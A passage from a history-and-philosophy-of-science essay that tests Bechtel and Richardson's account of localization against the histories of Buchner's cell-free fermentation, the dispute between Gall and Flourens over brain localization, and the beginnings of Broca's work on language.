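Buchner's own accounts are more misleading. *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* (1897) opens by announcing a solution to the problem of separating fermentation from living cells. The medical research appears only at the end, where Buchner mentions that colleagues in Munich are using the method on pathogenic bacteria. *Cell-free fermentation*, his 1907 Nobel lecture, presents the crushing of yeast as a way to find out whether the contents of the cell could do anything by themselves, a question raised by Nägeli's theory. It doesn't mention that the sugar was a preservative. This is reordering, because it turns a question that the juice later answered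 into the reason for making it. A philosopher who relied on the lecture would think that Buchner had deliberately searched for the part of the cell responsible for fermentation, which would be a better example of localization than what actually happened.

Buchner got about 500 cubic centimetres of juice from a kilogram of yeast and mixed samples with equal volumes of concentrated sugar solution. Carbon dioxide began to appear within an hour and continued for days. In two experiments he found 1.2 and 2.1 grams of new alcohol, after subtracting what was already clinging to the yeast. The juice fermented cane sugar, glucose, fructose and maltose, but not lactose or mannitol, which living brewer's yeast cannot ferment either.

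Buchner concluded that a dissolved substance, zymase, caused fermentation and was "undoubtedly a protein". The juice seemed to ferment sugar through a parchment membrane, so he thought that yeast probably secreted zymase and that sugar fermented mostly outside the cell. A year later he withdrew the parchment observation. He had assigned fermentation to a single substance before he knew where in the living system it acted.

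### Who doubted the result?

Others had crushed yeast before Buchner. In 1846 Lüdersdorff ground a gram of it for an hour, added sugar and saw no bubbles. In the early 1870s Marie von Manasseïn ground yeast with powdered rock crystal and got fermentation, but unbroken cells remained in the product. Buchner's method needed only a few minutes of grinding, which left less time for the contents to change.

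Several researchers who tried to repeat Buchner's experiment in 1897 and 1898 got inactive juice. Two of them, Will and Reynolds Green, soon succeeded, and much turned out to depend on the yeast. Munich yeast worked well, English brewers' yeasts usually gave weaker juice, and one Paris yeast later gave an inactive extract. Harden suggests that Pasteur, who had himself tried grinding and freezing yeast, probably chose an unsuitable kind and so missed making the discovery more than thirty years before Buchner. This is a guess, since nobody could test Pasteur's yeast, but the timing of the discovery may have depended heavily on which yeast the local brewery used.

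Another objection was that microbes in the juice caused the fermentation. Buchner's own cultures had grown between 50 and 100 colonies on each of three plates. He replied that these were too few for the amount of liquid he had used, and that fermentation began too quickly for microbes to explain it. He and his colleague Rapp then showed that the juice still caused fermentation when antiseptics were present and after it had passed through a fine porcelain filter. When Max Delbrück and Lange put ten times as many yeast cells as the juice normally contained into a concentrated sugar solution, they saw no fermentation.

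The most serious critics accepted that the juice contained too few whole cells to explain the fermentation, but thought it might contain living fragments of protoplasm, the semi-liquid contents of the cell. Their experimental evidence was that many antiseptics affected the juice and living yeast in similar ways, the juice soon lost its power, diluting it with water weakened it, and it fermented a little even without added sugar.

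Buchner and his colleagues answered by treating the juice and the yeast in ways that living matter should not survive:

- They added toluene, which stops living yeast from fermenting sugar. The juice went on fermenting.
- They dried the juice, or precipitated it with alcohol and ether, and obtained powders that still fermented sugar.
- They dried yeast and heated it for six hours at 100 °C. It could no longer grow, but it could still ferment.
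- They killed yeast with acetone, ground it, and precipitated the juice. The resulting powder was active too.

None of these experiments ended the dispute alone. Defenders of the protoplasm explanation could always suppose that the fragments were tougher or smaller than anyone had thought, and Harden lists a publication on that side as late as 1906. But the fragments would have had to pass through porcelain and survive treatments that kill every known microbe. Harden concluded that anyone who still called them alive would need a new conception of life. This is a good argument, though it makes the alternative implausible rather than refuting it directly. Saying that Buchner settled the matter in 1897 compresses the history, since persuading the critics took most of a decade.

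The critics were also right that the juice lost its power unusually fast. Buchner first attributed this to an enzyme in the juice that digests proteins, and adding digestive enzymes from animals did speed up the loss. But by 1907 he and a colleague, F. Klatte, had found that adding boiled juice to juice that had stopped fermenting after four days could restore all its power, and sometimes double it. Boiling destroys zymase, so the boiled juice must have supplied something else that zymase needed and that had run out. Critics had used the juice's short life as evidence for living fragments, but it was partly due to the loss of this other substance.

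### Was it a contest between mechanism and vitalism?

Popular accounts often say that Buchner's cell-free extract settled what causes fermentation. *Eduard Buchner*, a page on the Nobel Prize website, says that the role of microorganisms in fermentation raised the question of a special life force. Shao (2023) writes that before the twentieth century people generally supported vitalism, which Shao describes as the belief that metabolism requires living cells. These are different claims, because someone can think that a process happens only in living cells without thinking that a special force drives it.

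Scientists at the time did use the word "vitalist". In 1839 the chemist Justus von Liebig attacked the "vitalist theory of fermentation", the idea that yeast is a living organism whose activity causes fermentation. Buchner used "vitalistic" in much the same way in his Nobel lecture. He said that the vitalistic view and the enzyme theory had now been reconciled, and that neither the physiologists nor the chemists had won.

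Harden suspects that in the early debate, Liebig and Jacob Berzelius did not want to attribute a chemical change as important as fermentation to a vital force so soon after Friedrich Wöhler had made urea artificially in 1828. But Barnett reports in *Beginnings of microbiology and biochemistry* that historians disagree about this, because some have pointed out that the same chemists continued to believe in a vital force.

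By the 1890s the question was narrower. Nägeli had proposed that molecules in living protoplasm pass their motion to the sugar and shake it apart. His theory required living matter but no special force. The critics who believed that Buchner's juice contained living fragments were extending this theory to cover it. Buchner's own view was not far from theirs in 1897, when he wrote that zymase was much closer to living protoplasm than was invertin, a yeast enzyme that splits cane sugar. He left open whether zymase belonged with the known enzymes.

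### Was Pasteur a vitalist?

Bechtel places Pasteur in a "biological tradition" whose members emphasized special laws governing living things. This emphasis is close to what philosophers usually mean by vitalism, and Schriefers explicitly calls Pasteur's interpretation of fermentation vitalistic.

Pasteur held that fermentation depends on life. He wrote in 1860 that the chemical act begins and ends with a vital one, and he was still defending this in 1875. Buchner's juice showed that he was wrong. But Pasteur also said in the 1860 paper that he was completely ignorant of what the chemical act consisted in. He considered whether yeast produces a substance like pepsin, the digestive enzyme of the stomach, which then acts on the sugar. He wrote of this and a rival hypothesis, "I neither admit them nor reject them". His attempts to extract an active substance from yeast suggest that he took the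 possibility seriously.

Pasteur's dispute with the chemist Marcellin Berthelot also fits the label badly. Before yeast ferments cane sugar, something splits it into glucose and fructose. Pasteur thought succinic acid, an ordinary by-product of fermentation, split the sugar. Berthelot showed that succinic acid had almost no effect under the same conditions, whereas yeast split the sugar even when he added bicarbonate to neutralize any acid. He then extracted the enzyme responsible. In this case, Pasteur's mistaken explanation was a simpler chemical one than Berthelot's.

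The best evidence for calling Pasteur a vitalist comes from his earlier work on crystals. Some molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, and a substance that contains only one form rotates polarized light. In 1853 Pasteur wrote that a non-living body never produces such a substance. This is a general claim about what only life can do, but it is about where these substances come from and doesn't attribute them to a non-chemical force.

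Calling Pasteur a "vitalist" is therefore accurate if it means only that he thought fermentation required living cells, but misleading if it suggests that he thought chemistry could never explain the process. The distinction matters because *Discovering Complexity* discusses the vitalists alongside Flourens in a chapter on the rejection of mechanism, while Pasteur doubted that anyone had found the part responsible for fermentation but had not given up looking for it.

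Buchner answered the question of whether the living cell could be replaced by something taken out of it. That question came after the debate between Pasteur and Liebig, so it would be an anachronism to say that he settled their debate. Liebig had argued that yeast causes fermentation because it is decomposing. Pasteur answered by growing yeast in a solution of sugar, ammonium tartrate and mineral salts, which contained nothing that could decompose in the way Liebig required.

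### From one enzyme to an organized system

Harden and William Young showed in 1906 that zymase alone could not ferment sugar. They separated yeast juice into two portions with a gelatine filter, and neither portion fermented sugar until they mixed them again. One contained a small molecule that survived boiling, which they called the coenzyme. Buchner had added boiled juice years earlier without discovering it. He thought he had missed it because Munich yeast contains so much coenzyme that adding more makes little difference.

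Harden and Young also found that adding phosphate made the juice ferment faster for a while, and that the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate. The phosphate ended up attached to sugar in a compound called hexosediphosphate. By 1908 they had a scheme with two reactions:

1. 2 sugar + 2 phosphate → 2 alcohol + 2 carbon dioxide + 2 water + hexosediphosphate
2. hexosediphosphate + 2 water → sugar + 2 phosphate

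Adding these reactions together cancels the phosphate, as ornithine cancels in Krebs's urea cycle, and leaves the ordinary equation for fermentation. The second reaction is slow, which would explain why fermentation slows once the free phosphate runs out.

The scheme was wrong, because hexosediphosphate is on the main route from sugar to alcohol. Harden and Young excluded it because it fermented much more slowly than sugar, and biochemists assumed that any true intermediate must ferment at least as fast. That assumption seems reasonable if the product of each reaction simply passes into the next reaction. But according to Bechtel, preparing the juice had destroyed enzymes needed to process hexosediphosphate, so it behaved differently in the juice than in a living cell.

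Neuberg and Kerb accordingly left phosphate out of their linear scheme. They proposed that sugar splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal, which leads to pyruvic acid and then to acetaldehyde. Once the process is under way, it runs:

1. methylglyoxal + acetaldehyde + water → pyruvic acid + alcohol
2. pyruvic acid → acetaldehyde + carbon dioxide

Methylglyoxal failed the same test as hexosediphosphate because living yeast could not ferment it. This time biochemists excused the failure as an effect of adding the substance from outside the cell, and the scheme remained popular for twenty years. In 1933 Gustav Embden and his colleagues replaced its intermediates with versions that carried phosphate. Others had already found much of the evidence for this but interpreted it differently.

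Later work showed why the organization matters. The pathway produces ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to most processes in the cell, but its first steps consume ATP. Bechtel describes a mutant yeast that lacks a control on those first steps and fails to grow, even though it has plenty of glucose and the rest of the pathway is intact. Someone who knew only what each enzyme does would have trouble explaining why.

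### Does the book's argument depend on the simplified history?

The strongest objection concerns the order of events, since the book's account moves from simple hypotheses to complex ones. Richard Neumeister and Augustin Wroblewski proposed that fermentation needed several enzymes within a few years of Buchner's discovery. The coenzyme and the phosphate cycle also came before Neuberg and Kerb's linear scheme, and even that scheme contains a small cycle, because the second reaction regenerates the acetaldehyde that the first one uses. Reading the book's three stages as successive periods therefore changes the order of the history. If simple and complex hypotheses were available together, the apparent progression might come from how Bechtel and Richardson arranged them.

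One can reply that the argument concerns which explanations researchers accepted, not which ones somebody had suggested. Buchner attributed fermentation to one substance, zymase. Experiments with the juice then showed that zymase needed a coenzyme and phosphate. By 1907 he was ready to divide it into two enzymes, one that made lactic acid from sugar and another that split the lactic acid. The accepted linear scheme later failed because it left out phosphate. None of this depends on why the Buchner brothers crushed yeast, how long critics kept objecting or whether Pasteur was a vitalist.

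The reply succeeds for the claim that one supposed agent gave way to an organized set of reactions, but less so for the psychological claim about why researchers began with one agent. If Buchner had preferred a single enzyme because it was simpler to investigate, his choice would be good evidence for the heuristic, especially as a more complex alternative was available. But Bechtel says Neumeister and Wroblewski's proposal was rejected because they had linked their enzymes to the protoplasm theory, while Buchner and others now thought a purely chemical account was possible.

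## How accurate is the story of Gall's error and Flourens's refutation?

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a German physician, thought that the brain consists of many organs, each responsible for one talent or inclination, and that the skull's shape shows their size. Pierre Flourens (1794–1867), a French physiologist, removed parts of animals' brains and concluded that the cerebral hemispheres, the two large halves of the upper brain, act as a single organ. Bechtel and Richardson use Gall to illustrate direct localization and discuss Flourens in the next chapter, on the rejection of mechanism.

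The familiar story is roughly correct that Gall divided the mind wrongly, but mostly wrong that Flourens refuted him by experiment, because Flourens's experiments on the hemispheres could not have shown whether Gall was right.

### What do the philosophers say about Gall and Flourens?

Bechtel later returned to Gall in a paper with the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki. Zawidzki and Bechtel (2005), in *Gall's legacy revisited*, attribute four main assumptions to him:

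- The skull fits the brain closely, so its shape is a guide to the shape of the brain.
- The mind consists of distinct faculties, such as verbal memory, which vary in strength from person to person. Gall listed 27.
- Each faculty has its own place in the brain.
- A stronger faculty has a larger organ.

Zawidzki and Bechtel think Gall was wrong about skulls and about size, although the mistake about size has a modern counterpart in the assumption that a more active brain area has a higher metabolism. If all four of Gall's assumptions had been true, it would have made sense to compare people's skulls with their talents. But Gall did this badly, because he concentrated on people with an exceptional ability or deficiency and looked for a bump or a hollow in the expected place.

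Gall also decided what the faculties were before he considered the structure of the brain, and wrote that anatomy had only confirmed what he had found by other means. Zawidzki and Bechtel contrast this with modern neuroscience, in which discoveries about the brain often lead researchers to revise their list of mental operations.

Even if Gall had been right, his localizations would have explained little, as direct localizations usually do. If the brain had an organ of verbal memory, researchers would still have to find out how it enabled people to remember words.

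Zawidzki and Bechtel describe Flourens as a dualist, someone who believes that the mind is not physical. They say that experiments on pigeons influenced him but that his motives came largely from the philosophy of René Descartes. They also compare opponents of localization in psychology with the vitalists in biology, who in their view were often right to criticize simple mechanistic accounts but offered little method of their own.

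### How did Gall choose his faculties?

According to Robert Young's *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, the standard history of the subject, Gall's ideas began with his schoolmates. He noticed that those who easily learned things by heart had large, prominent eyes, and he noticed the same thing at university. When he studied medicine, his teachers said much about the functions of muscles and viscera but nothing about those of the parts of the brain. He concluded that a large area of the brain behind the eyes was pushing them forward.

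Young, in *The Functions of the Brain*, sets out this reasoning as a chain:

striking behaviour → faculty → organ in the brain → prominence on the skull.

Gall inferred a strong faculty from a remarkable talent, a large organ from a strong faculty, and a bump on the skull from a large organ.

Gall's faculties were the most original part of his scheme. Many philosophers of the time, especially in France, thought that the mind acquires all its abilities through sensation. They described the mind with general categories such as attention, comparison, reasoning and desire. Gall objected that everyone has these, so they could not explain why one person is musical and another is not, or why species differ in their habits. He compared the philosophers to a naturalist who studies gold and copper using only the properties that all bodies share, such as weight and extension.

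Gall therefore looked for faculties that varied. He visited schools, prisons and asylums, read biographies and compared animal species. Young considers this a real advance because it made the division of the mind a question for observation. Several of Gall's faculties, including maternal behaviour, the sense of locality and numerical ability, correspond to subjects neuroscientists later investigated. Young declines to list all the correspondences because the terms have changed meaning so much that the list would be "an elaborate pun".

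It is therefore a little unfair to say only that Gall divided the mind wrongly. He had good reasons to reject the existing division, but his own explanations, as Young points out, were circular. Saying that a mother loves her children because she has a strong faculty of "love of offspring" is like the claim of a doctor in Molière that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This criticism fits well with Bechtel and Richardson's view that direct localizations explain little.

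Young's other criticism is a more serious problem for their account of discovery. He argues that Gall's method helped Gall form hypotheses but gave him no way to test them. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people with excellent memories have prominent eyes. This supports Gall only if fewer than 30 out of 100 people with ordinary memories have them, which he could not learn by studying people with excellent memories. Gall also assumed only that the skull matches the brain "in most cases", so he could dismiss anyone with the talent but not the bump as an exception.

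Gall's collecting had the same weakness. Van Wyhe (2002) reports in *The authority of human nature* that by 1802 Gall had 300 human skulls and 120 plaster casts. He wanted the skulls of people who had been unusually brave, cunning or murderous, and Vienna's minister of police helped him get those of criminals. He kept gathering confirmations for the rest of his life and never substantially changed the system he had formulated in the 1790s.

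Bechtel and Richardson recommend starting with a simple hypothesis because scientists can learn from how it fails. Gall's simple hypothesis is a good example of a direct localization, but a poor example of how scientists learn from one, because he collected evidence in a way that made failure almost impossible to notice.

The historians Stanley Finger and Paul Eling, who have recently reassessed Gall's work, point out that he used other methods besides studying skulls, and that he placed at least four of his early faculties in structures beneath the hemispheres. He put the reproductive drive in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, partly because of differences between the sexes in humans and other animals. Young adds that Gall used evidence from child development, ageing and brain disease to show that the mind depends on the brain. Even Flourens credited him with establishing this. But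 Young thinks that direct study of the brain played almost no part in how Gall located the organs of particular faculties.

### Which ideas were Gall's and which were the phrenologists'?

Gall called his system *Schädellehre* (doctrine of the skull), *Organologie* and eventually "the physiology of the brain". He disliked the name "phrenology" and did not use it for his system. The English naturalist Thomas Forster coined the word in 1815, and it came into general use in the 1820s. Van Wyhe regards the histories of Gall and of phrenology as "two different books".

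The popular movement owed more to Gall's assistant, Johann Spurzheim, who broke with him in 1813. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Rise of Phrenology in Edinburgh*, Spurzheim wanted to use his and Gall's discoveries for social and penal reform. BBC Science Focus's *Phrenology* describes how he changed the doctrine by adding eight organs and renaming the faculties. Gall had held that the faculties were innate and fixed, but Spurzheim thought that education could enlarge or reduce people's organs and so change their behavior.

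Because of this difference, a follower of Gall might use the theory to explain why a thief stole, whereas a follower of Spurzheim might hope to reform the thief. Gall founded no societies, but George Combe, an Edinburgh lawyer converted by Spurzheim's lectures, helped found one in 1820. It eventually had more than 600 members, about 100 of them medical men, according to *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society* (2002). Combe's book *The Constitution of Man* (1828) had sold 100,000 copies in Britain by 1860 and twice as many in America, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Phrenology and Edinburgh*.

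Zawidzki and Bechtel partly mix Gall's doctrine with Spurzheim's. They illustrate Gall's map of the brain with a figure from a work by Spurzheim dated 1834, six years after Gall's death. They also list "destructiveness" among Gall's faculties, but that was Spurzheim's name for what Gall had called the faculty of murder. Gall's major published works list 27 organs, while people who heard or summarized his earlier lectures reported between 29 and 33. He usually gave each organ several names to show that he did not know its function exactly, and he disapproved of the certainty that a single name implied.

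None of these slips affects the philosophers' argument, which depends only on the claim that each faculty has one organ. But a reader who mistakes Spurzheim's tidy map for Gall's will overestimate Gall's confidence in the details.

Even careful historians have repeated stories about Gall that the phrenologists spread. The Austrian emperor banned his lectures in 1801, partly because they might lead to materialism, but van Wyhe found that Gall was not banished from Vienna. When he left in 1805, after his elderly father asked to see him, he intended to return. He then made a triumphant lecture tour of more than fifty cities. Combe and other British phrenologists included the banishment story in a history of persecution. Young states that the Catholic Church put Gall's books on its Index of forbidden works, a claim van Wyhe also calls unfounded.

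### What could Flourens's experiments show?

Earlier experimenters had pricked or compressed the brain without knowing exactly which parts they had damaged. Young explains that Flourens improved on their methods by exposing only the part he was operating on, removing it cleanly, controlling the bleeding and keeping the animal alive until the immediate effects of the operation had passed. Sometimes he watched an animal daily for months.

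Flourens used this method, called ablation, to assign different operations to different parts of the nervous system. An animal without its cerebellum could still move but could not coordinate its movements. An animal without its cerebral hemispheres became lethargic and moved only when prodded. He concluded that the hemispheres produce the will to move, the cerebellum coordinates the movement, and the spinal cord and the medulla, at the base of the brain, combine the muscular contractions that the nerves excite.

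That is a complex localization, since several parts perform several operations that together produce a voluntary movement. Young credits Flourens with the first experimental demonstration that parts of the brain have different functions. Classifying him simply as an opponent of localization is therefore misleading. He opposed it only within the hemispheres, where he placed perception, memory, judgement and will together. He also had a positive method, ablation, which later researchers used to establish the localization in the hemispheres that he had denied.

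Flourens's evidence that the hemispheres are a single organ came from removing them in successive slices. As he cut deeper, all the animal's mental abilities declined together. If he stopped early enough, they all returned together.

This result fits Gall's theory as well as Flourens's. Suppose the hemispheres contain 27 organs side by side, and an experimenter removes them in slices that each take a tenth of every organ. After four slices, every faculty has lost 40% of its organ, so all the faculties weaken at once. If the hemispheres are instead a single organ, four slices remove 40% of it, and all the faculties again weaken at once. To tell the theories apart, the experimenter would have to remove one supposed organ and leave the others intact.

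Gall saw this problem immediately. He wrote that Flourens "mutilates all the organs at once, weakens them all", and said that a million such experiments would prove nothing about localization. Even *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*, a passage in a textbook on the history of psychology, admits that Gall was at least partly right and that Flourens missed important effects.

The recovery that Flourens observed is also hard to interpret. According to the same passage, animals recovered best when they were young and had lost little tissue. Flourens chose young animals because their bones were soft, so he may have seen more recovery than he would have in adults.

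Flourens worked mainly with birds and applied his conclusions to people. Birds have little or no motor cortex, the area of the hemispheres that controls movement in mammals, so he was unlikely to find one. When the Italian anatomist Luigi Rolando reported that stimulating a pig's hemispheres produced movements, Flourens replied that the current must have spread to other structures. The neurologist David Ferrier, who later mapped the motor areas, accepted Flourens's results for birds but rejected extending them to higher animals.

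Flourens was also much less careful about behaviour than about surgery. He described a hen that had lived for five months without its hemispheres. He starved it for up to three days at a time, then put its beak into grain, but it did not eat. When he put sand into its beak, it swallowed the sand as it would have swallowed grain. He argued from observations like these that the hen could not perceive, and that without perception there is no memory, without memory no judgement, and without judgement no will. The hen had clearly lost something important, but the experiment did not show that perception, memory, judgement and will were the right categories, or that they all depended on the same tissue.

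Gall had complained about this. He thought the "mutilators" should first observe animals to find out which basic abilities to look for. Flourens agreed in principle that observation must come before experiment, but he took his mental categories from philosophy.

Flourens's experiments did count against one of Gall's 27 localizations, that of the reproductive drive in the cerebellum. Flourens had not designed them to test this claim, but he localized coordination in the cerebellum, and his results gave physiologists good reason to accept that function instead. Gall replied that ablation was imprecise, and that one could learn little about the sexual behaviour of an animal that was bleeding to death. This was a fair criticism of earlier experiments but less so of Flourens's, since his animals often lived for months.

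### Why did Flourens think that the hemispheres were one organ?

Flourens explained his reasons in *Examen de la phrénologie* (1842), twenty years after his first report on the brain and fourteen years after Gall's death. Descartes had argued that a mind, unlike a body, cannot be divided. Flourens accepted this and inferred that if the understanding is a unit, its organ must act as a unit too. He also thought that dividing the soul among parts of the brain would lead to materialism and threaten free will. In the English translation, *Phrenology Examined*, he dedicates the work to Descartes's memory.

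The translation of Flourens's *Phrenology examined* obscures his argument at one point. In an abridged version on Bechtel's course pages, Flourens writes that the seventeenth century "recovered from" the philosophy of Descartes, and asks whether the nineteenth is to recover from Gall's. This wording implies that Descartes's philosophy was harmful. Young corrects the verb to "enthroned", which fits the dedication and makes better sense of the question. Flourens was asking whether his own century would adopt Gall as its philosopher.

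According to *Theories of brain localization from Flourens to Lashley*, many of Flourens's contemporaries shared his belief that the mind is a single immaterial substance, and his doctrine of the brain's unity expressed that belief in physiological terms. The German physiologist Johannes Müller also thought that a change in the brain could alter the mind's actions but not the mind itself.

Gall had metaphysical assumptions too. Bynum (1976), in *Varieties of cartesian experience in early nineteenth century neurophysiology*, traces Gall's confidence in localization partly to a belief that the universe is designed. In a designed universe, every structure in an organism should suit a particular function, and the brain has many visibly different structures. Gall and Flourens each had a philosophical reason to expect a certain answer and a method that was unlikely to contradict it, so it would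 be a mistake to describe their dispute as one between speculation and experiment.

Zawidzki and Bechtel agree with Young about Flourens's motives. Unlike them, Young considers Flourens's experiments on the hemispheres inconclusive and the methods behind them valuable. This undermines the idea that Flourens's evidence refuted Gall, but not Bechtel and Richardson's criticism of direct localization, which never depended on that evidence.

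### Did social interests decide the dispute?

Patronage helps explain why most scientists sided with Flourens when his experiments had not settled the matter. Flourens arrived in Paris with a letter of introduction to Georges Cuvier, the most powerful scientist in France, who supported him at every stage of his career. Gall gave popular lectures for money and never won the support of the scientific elite. In 1808 he and Spurzheim submitted their work to the Institut de France, whose commission gave an ambiguous verdict on the anatomy and refused to consider the theory of faculties. Cuvier and two other members of that commission later sat on the one that praised Flourens. The Academy of Sciences turned Gall down for membership in 1821, a year before it heard Flourens's first report on the brain. Flourens therefore cannot have caused Gall's rejection by the Academy, though his experiments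 and his later book helped to make it permanent.

Historians have debated this kind of explanation most thoroughly for Edinburgh. In 1975 Geoffrey Cantor published a history of the phrenology debate there, and Steven Shapin responded in the same journal volume. Shapin (1975), in *Phrenological knowledge and the social structure of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh*, rejects accounts that treat knowledge as independent of society. He argues that one can explain the course of the conflict by its social setting and by what the ideas did for the people who held them, and he connects the dispute to class conflict in the city. A doctrine that allowed any patient person to judge character by touch might have appealed to people whom the universities ignored, and annoyed the professors of moral philosophy.

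In *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate*, Cantor (1975) accepts much of Shapin's history but denies that Shapin has explained the debate in social terms. Shapin might be right about who joined each side and what they wanted, but their arguments and evidence might still have affected what they believed.

Individual cases can be hard to fit into a class conflict. *Hamilton on Phrenology* argues that the philosopher William Hamilton attacked phrenology to advance his career rather than to defend his class. Hamilton read papers against phrenology to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1825 and 1826. In 1820 he had failed to become professor of moral philosophy because he was a Whig and the successful candidate was a Tory. The evidence for this motive is thin, since an attack that helped someone's career need not have been made for that reason. Personal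 ambition is also still a social motive, so the example counts against Shapin's choice of cause more than against his general approach.

Phrenology also attracted people with very different politics. Roger Cooter, who wrote a history of its popularity in nineteenth-century Britain, considered Gall's system "virtually synonymous with social unorthodoxy and dissent". Van Wyhe disagrees, at least about Gall, whom he portrays as seeking recognition from the elite and largely getting it. Tabea Cornel's *Something Old, Something New* (2018) describes how the American reformers Samuel Howe and Horace Mann used phrenology to support their plans for schools, health care and prisons. But Cornel also cites the educationist Stephen Tomlinson, who argues that its principles supported a classist, racist and sexist agenda. Phrenology's uses varied so much that one cannot tell from the doctrine alone whose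 interests it would serve.

One view is that this history doesn't contradict Bechtel and Richardson because it answers a different question. They ask what kind of hypothesis Gall proposed and why a person with limited time and memory might start with one like it. Shapin asks why certain people in one city accepted or attacked it a generation later. Both could be right, since a merchant who joined the Phrenological Society to improve his standing would still have been accepting a direct localization. Bechtel and Richardson also acknowledge that their model sets social circumstances aside.

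On the other view, the two accounts compete, because both try to explain why people believed something. If Edinburgh's phrenologists accepted the theory because it suited their plans for reform, their enthusiasm is not evidence that simple localizations appeal to limited minds. Shapin later extended his approach to disputes over the anatomy of the brain. If social interests affected even what people thought they saw in a dissected brain, historians cannot cleanly separate the scientific reasons from the social ones and tell the history of the scientific reasons alone.

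The first view seems right about Gall's own reasoning, and evidence from Edinburgh has little bearing on that. Even if van Wyhe is correct that Gall wanted status, this doesn't explain why he chose a theory that gave each talent its own organ, since many other theories could have brought him status. But the second view is right about how phrenology spread and declined. It became a mass movement after Flourens's experiments. Britain had 29 phrenological societies by 1832, and the British Phrenological Society lasted until 1967, a century after Flourens died. A philosopher who used phrenology to show that scientists abandon a direct localization when the evidence goes against it would have to deal with this social history.

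### Phrenology as praise and as insult

Later writers have often mentioned phrenology to promote or attack their contemporaries' ideas, and Cornel examines their strategies. In the 1840s the geologist Adam Sedgwick hated Robert Chambers's *Vestiges*, a popular book on evolution, and emphasized its links with phrenology, "that sinkhole of human folly and prating coxcombry". In 2001 the psychologist William Uttal attacked brain-imaging research in *The New Phrenology*, and critics have since made a similar charge against research on neural networks.

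Others have claimed Gall as an ancestor. In 1890 the physician Frederic Bateman called his work an "imperishable monument" and credited him with the first real impetus toward localization. The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived Gall's reputation in 1983 by comparing his faculties to modules, Fodor's term for specialized systems that process language or the input from a single sense. But Fodor's modules supply information to the rest of the mind, while Gall's faculties were supposed to account for whole talents and inclinations. Ylikoski instead treats phrenology as a crude form of localization and distinguishes it from the respectable kind.

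Praise and insults like these can be fair, but they encourage people to remember Gall as a type and forget when he lived. Gall described his system in print in 1798 and died in 1828. Paul Broca, the French surgeon who connected an area of the left hemisphere with speech, published his report in 1861. Yet according to *Localization of function taken to the extreme*, a passage in an introductory psychology textbook, work by "Broca and others" on language and the brain led to a popular belief that all aspects of thought and personality have places in the brain, and this belief culminated in phrenology, "developed by the German physician Franz Joseph Gall".

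The textbook puts these events in the wrong order, which changes the meaning of the episode. It says that scientists made a sound discovery and the public then exaggerated it. *The birth of localization theory* (2010) correctly reports that Gall made localization central to his work, that his theory of bumps fell into disrepute, and that Broca and others then advanced the idea of localization by studying patients who had lost their speech. Bechtel and Richardson also get the order right. Their account depends on it, because someone who believed the textbook would mistake Gall's direct localizations for a corruption of later science, when they were one of its starting points.

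A similar mistake appears in a 2021 article in Hektoen International, an online journal of medical history, which states that Napoleon had Flourens investigate Gall. Flourens turned 14 in 1808, when the commission of the Institut examined Gall's work, and Napoleon was dead by the time Flourens presented his first experiments on the brain in 1822. The story probably merges Flourens with that commission. It makes the refutation look like a direct response to Gall's arrival in Paris, but the two were fifteen years apart.

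## What did Broca establish about language and the brain?

Bechtel's shortest account of this episode is a single sentence in the paper on Gall that he wrote with Zawidzki. They write that Paul Broca identified a region of the brain in 1861 as potentially responsible for articulate language, and that "shortly after", in 1874, the German neurologist Carl Wernicke identified a second region, where damage causes a different language deficit. Zawidzki and Bechtel use the two discoveries to illustrate that, in direct localization, the part to which researchers first assign an activity often turns out to be only one of several that contribute to it.

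The discoveries were thirteen years apart, so "shortly after" compresses the story. In *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, Bechtel compresses another part of it, giving 1861 as the date when Broca localized articulate speech in the left prefrontal cortex. Broca's two patients of that year did have damage on the left, but he didn't argue at length that the side mattered until 1865. Bechtel is only introducing other topics in these passages, so nobody would expect a full history. But a reader could easily draw three conclusions that need correcting: that Broca found the language centre, that it soon proved inadequate, and that Wernicke therefore added another.

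### Speech and the frontal lobes before 1861

Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, a Paris physician who had trained partly under Gall, argued in 1825 that people lose their speech when disease damages the frontal lobes. According to Young, Bouillaud supported Gall's general conclusion but changed the method, comparing patients' symptoms with the damage found in their brains after death rather than comparing talents with skulls. In the same year he published 114 observations of frontal disease in people with lost or defective speech.

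Bouillaud also divided speech into two operations. One patient might lose the memory for words, while another might remember the words but lose control of the movements needed to pronounce them. Many colleagues opposed him, partly because his theory reminded them of phrenology. In 1848 he offered 500 francs to anyone who could produce a case of severe frontal damage without disturbed speech.

### The debate at the Anthropological Society

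Broca was a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital and the secretary of the Anthropological Society of Paris, which he helped found in 1859. In *Re-examining Paul Broca's initial presentation of M. Leborgne*, Lorch (2011) reconstructs what happened at the Society from its published proceedings for January to June 1861. Broca wrote those proceedings himself, so Lorch warns that they may favour his side.

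The members were mainly arguing about brain size. On 21 February the anatomist Louis Pierre Gratiolet discussed an unusually large skull from Mexico and denied that brain volume has anything to do with intelligence. Broca, who was comparing the skulls of different races, disagreed. Then Ernest Auburtin, Bouillaud's son-in-law, accused Gratiolet of defending Flourens's doctrine that the hemispheres act as a single organ. Auburtin described one of his patients, who had lost all speech without any paralysis. An autopsy had found damage only in the frontal lobes. Two weeks later the members heard about another patient with failing speech, whom the young physician Eugène Dally had studied. So Broca was not the first to present such a case, even to his own society.

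On 4 April Auburtin pointed to a living patient who had lost his speech, and promised to give up Bouillaud's doctrine if the autopsy did not find damage mainly in the frontal lobes. He held that loss of speech is a sure sign of frontal damage, but not that frontal damage always abolishes speech. If someone with damaged frontal lobes still spoke, Auburtin could reply that the damage had missed the crucial part. He would accept such a case as a refutation only if disease had destroyed all the frontal convolutions, the folds of the brain's surface, on both sides.

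A week later a man of about fifty named Leborgne came into Broca's care with gangrene of the right leg. For 21 years he had answered every question with the syllable "tan", except when he was angry enough to swear. His right arm and leg were paralysed, but he could gesture with his left hand. When Broca asked how long he had been in the hospital, Leborgne opened his hand four times and held up one finger, which was correct. Broca invited Auburtin to examine him and predict where the damage would be. Auburtin said it must have started in one of the frontal lobes. Leborgne died on 17 April, and Broca showed his brain to the society the next day.

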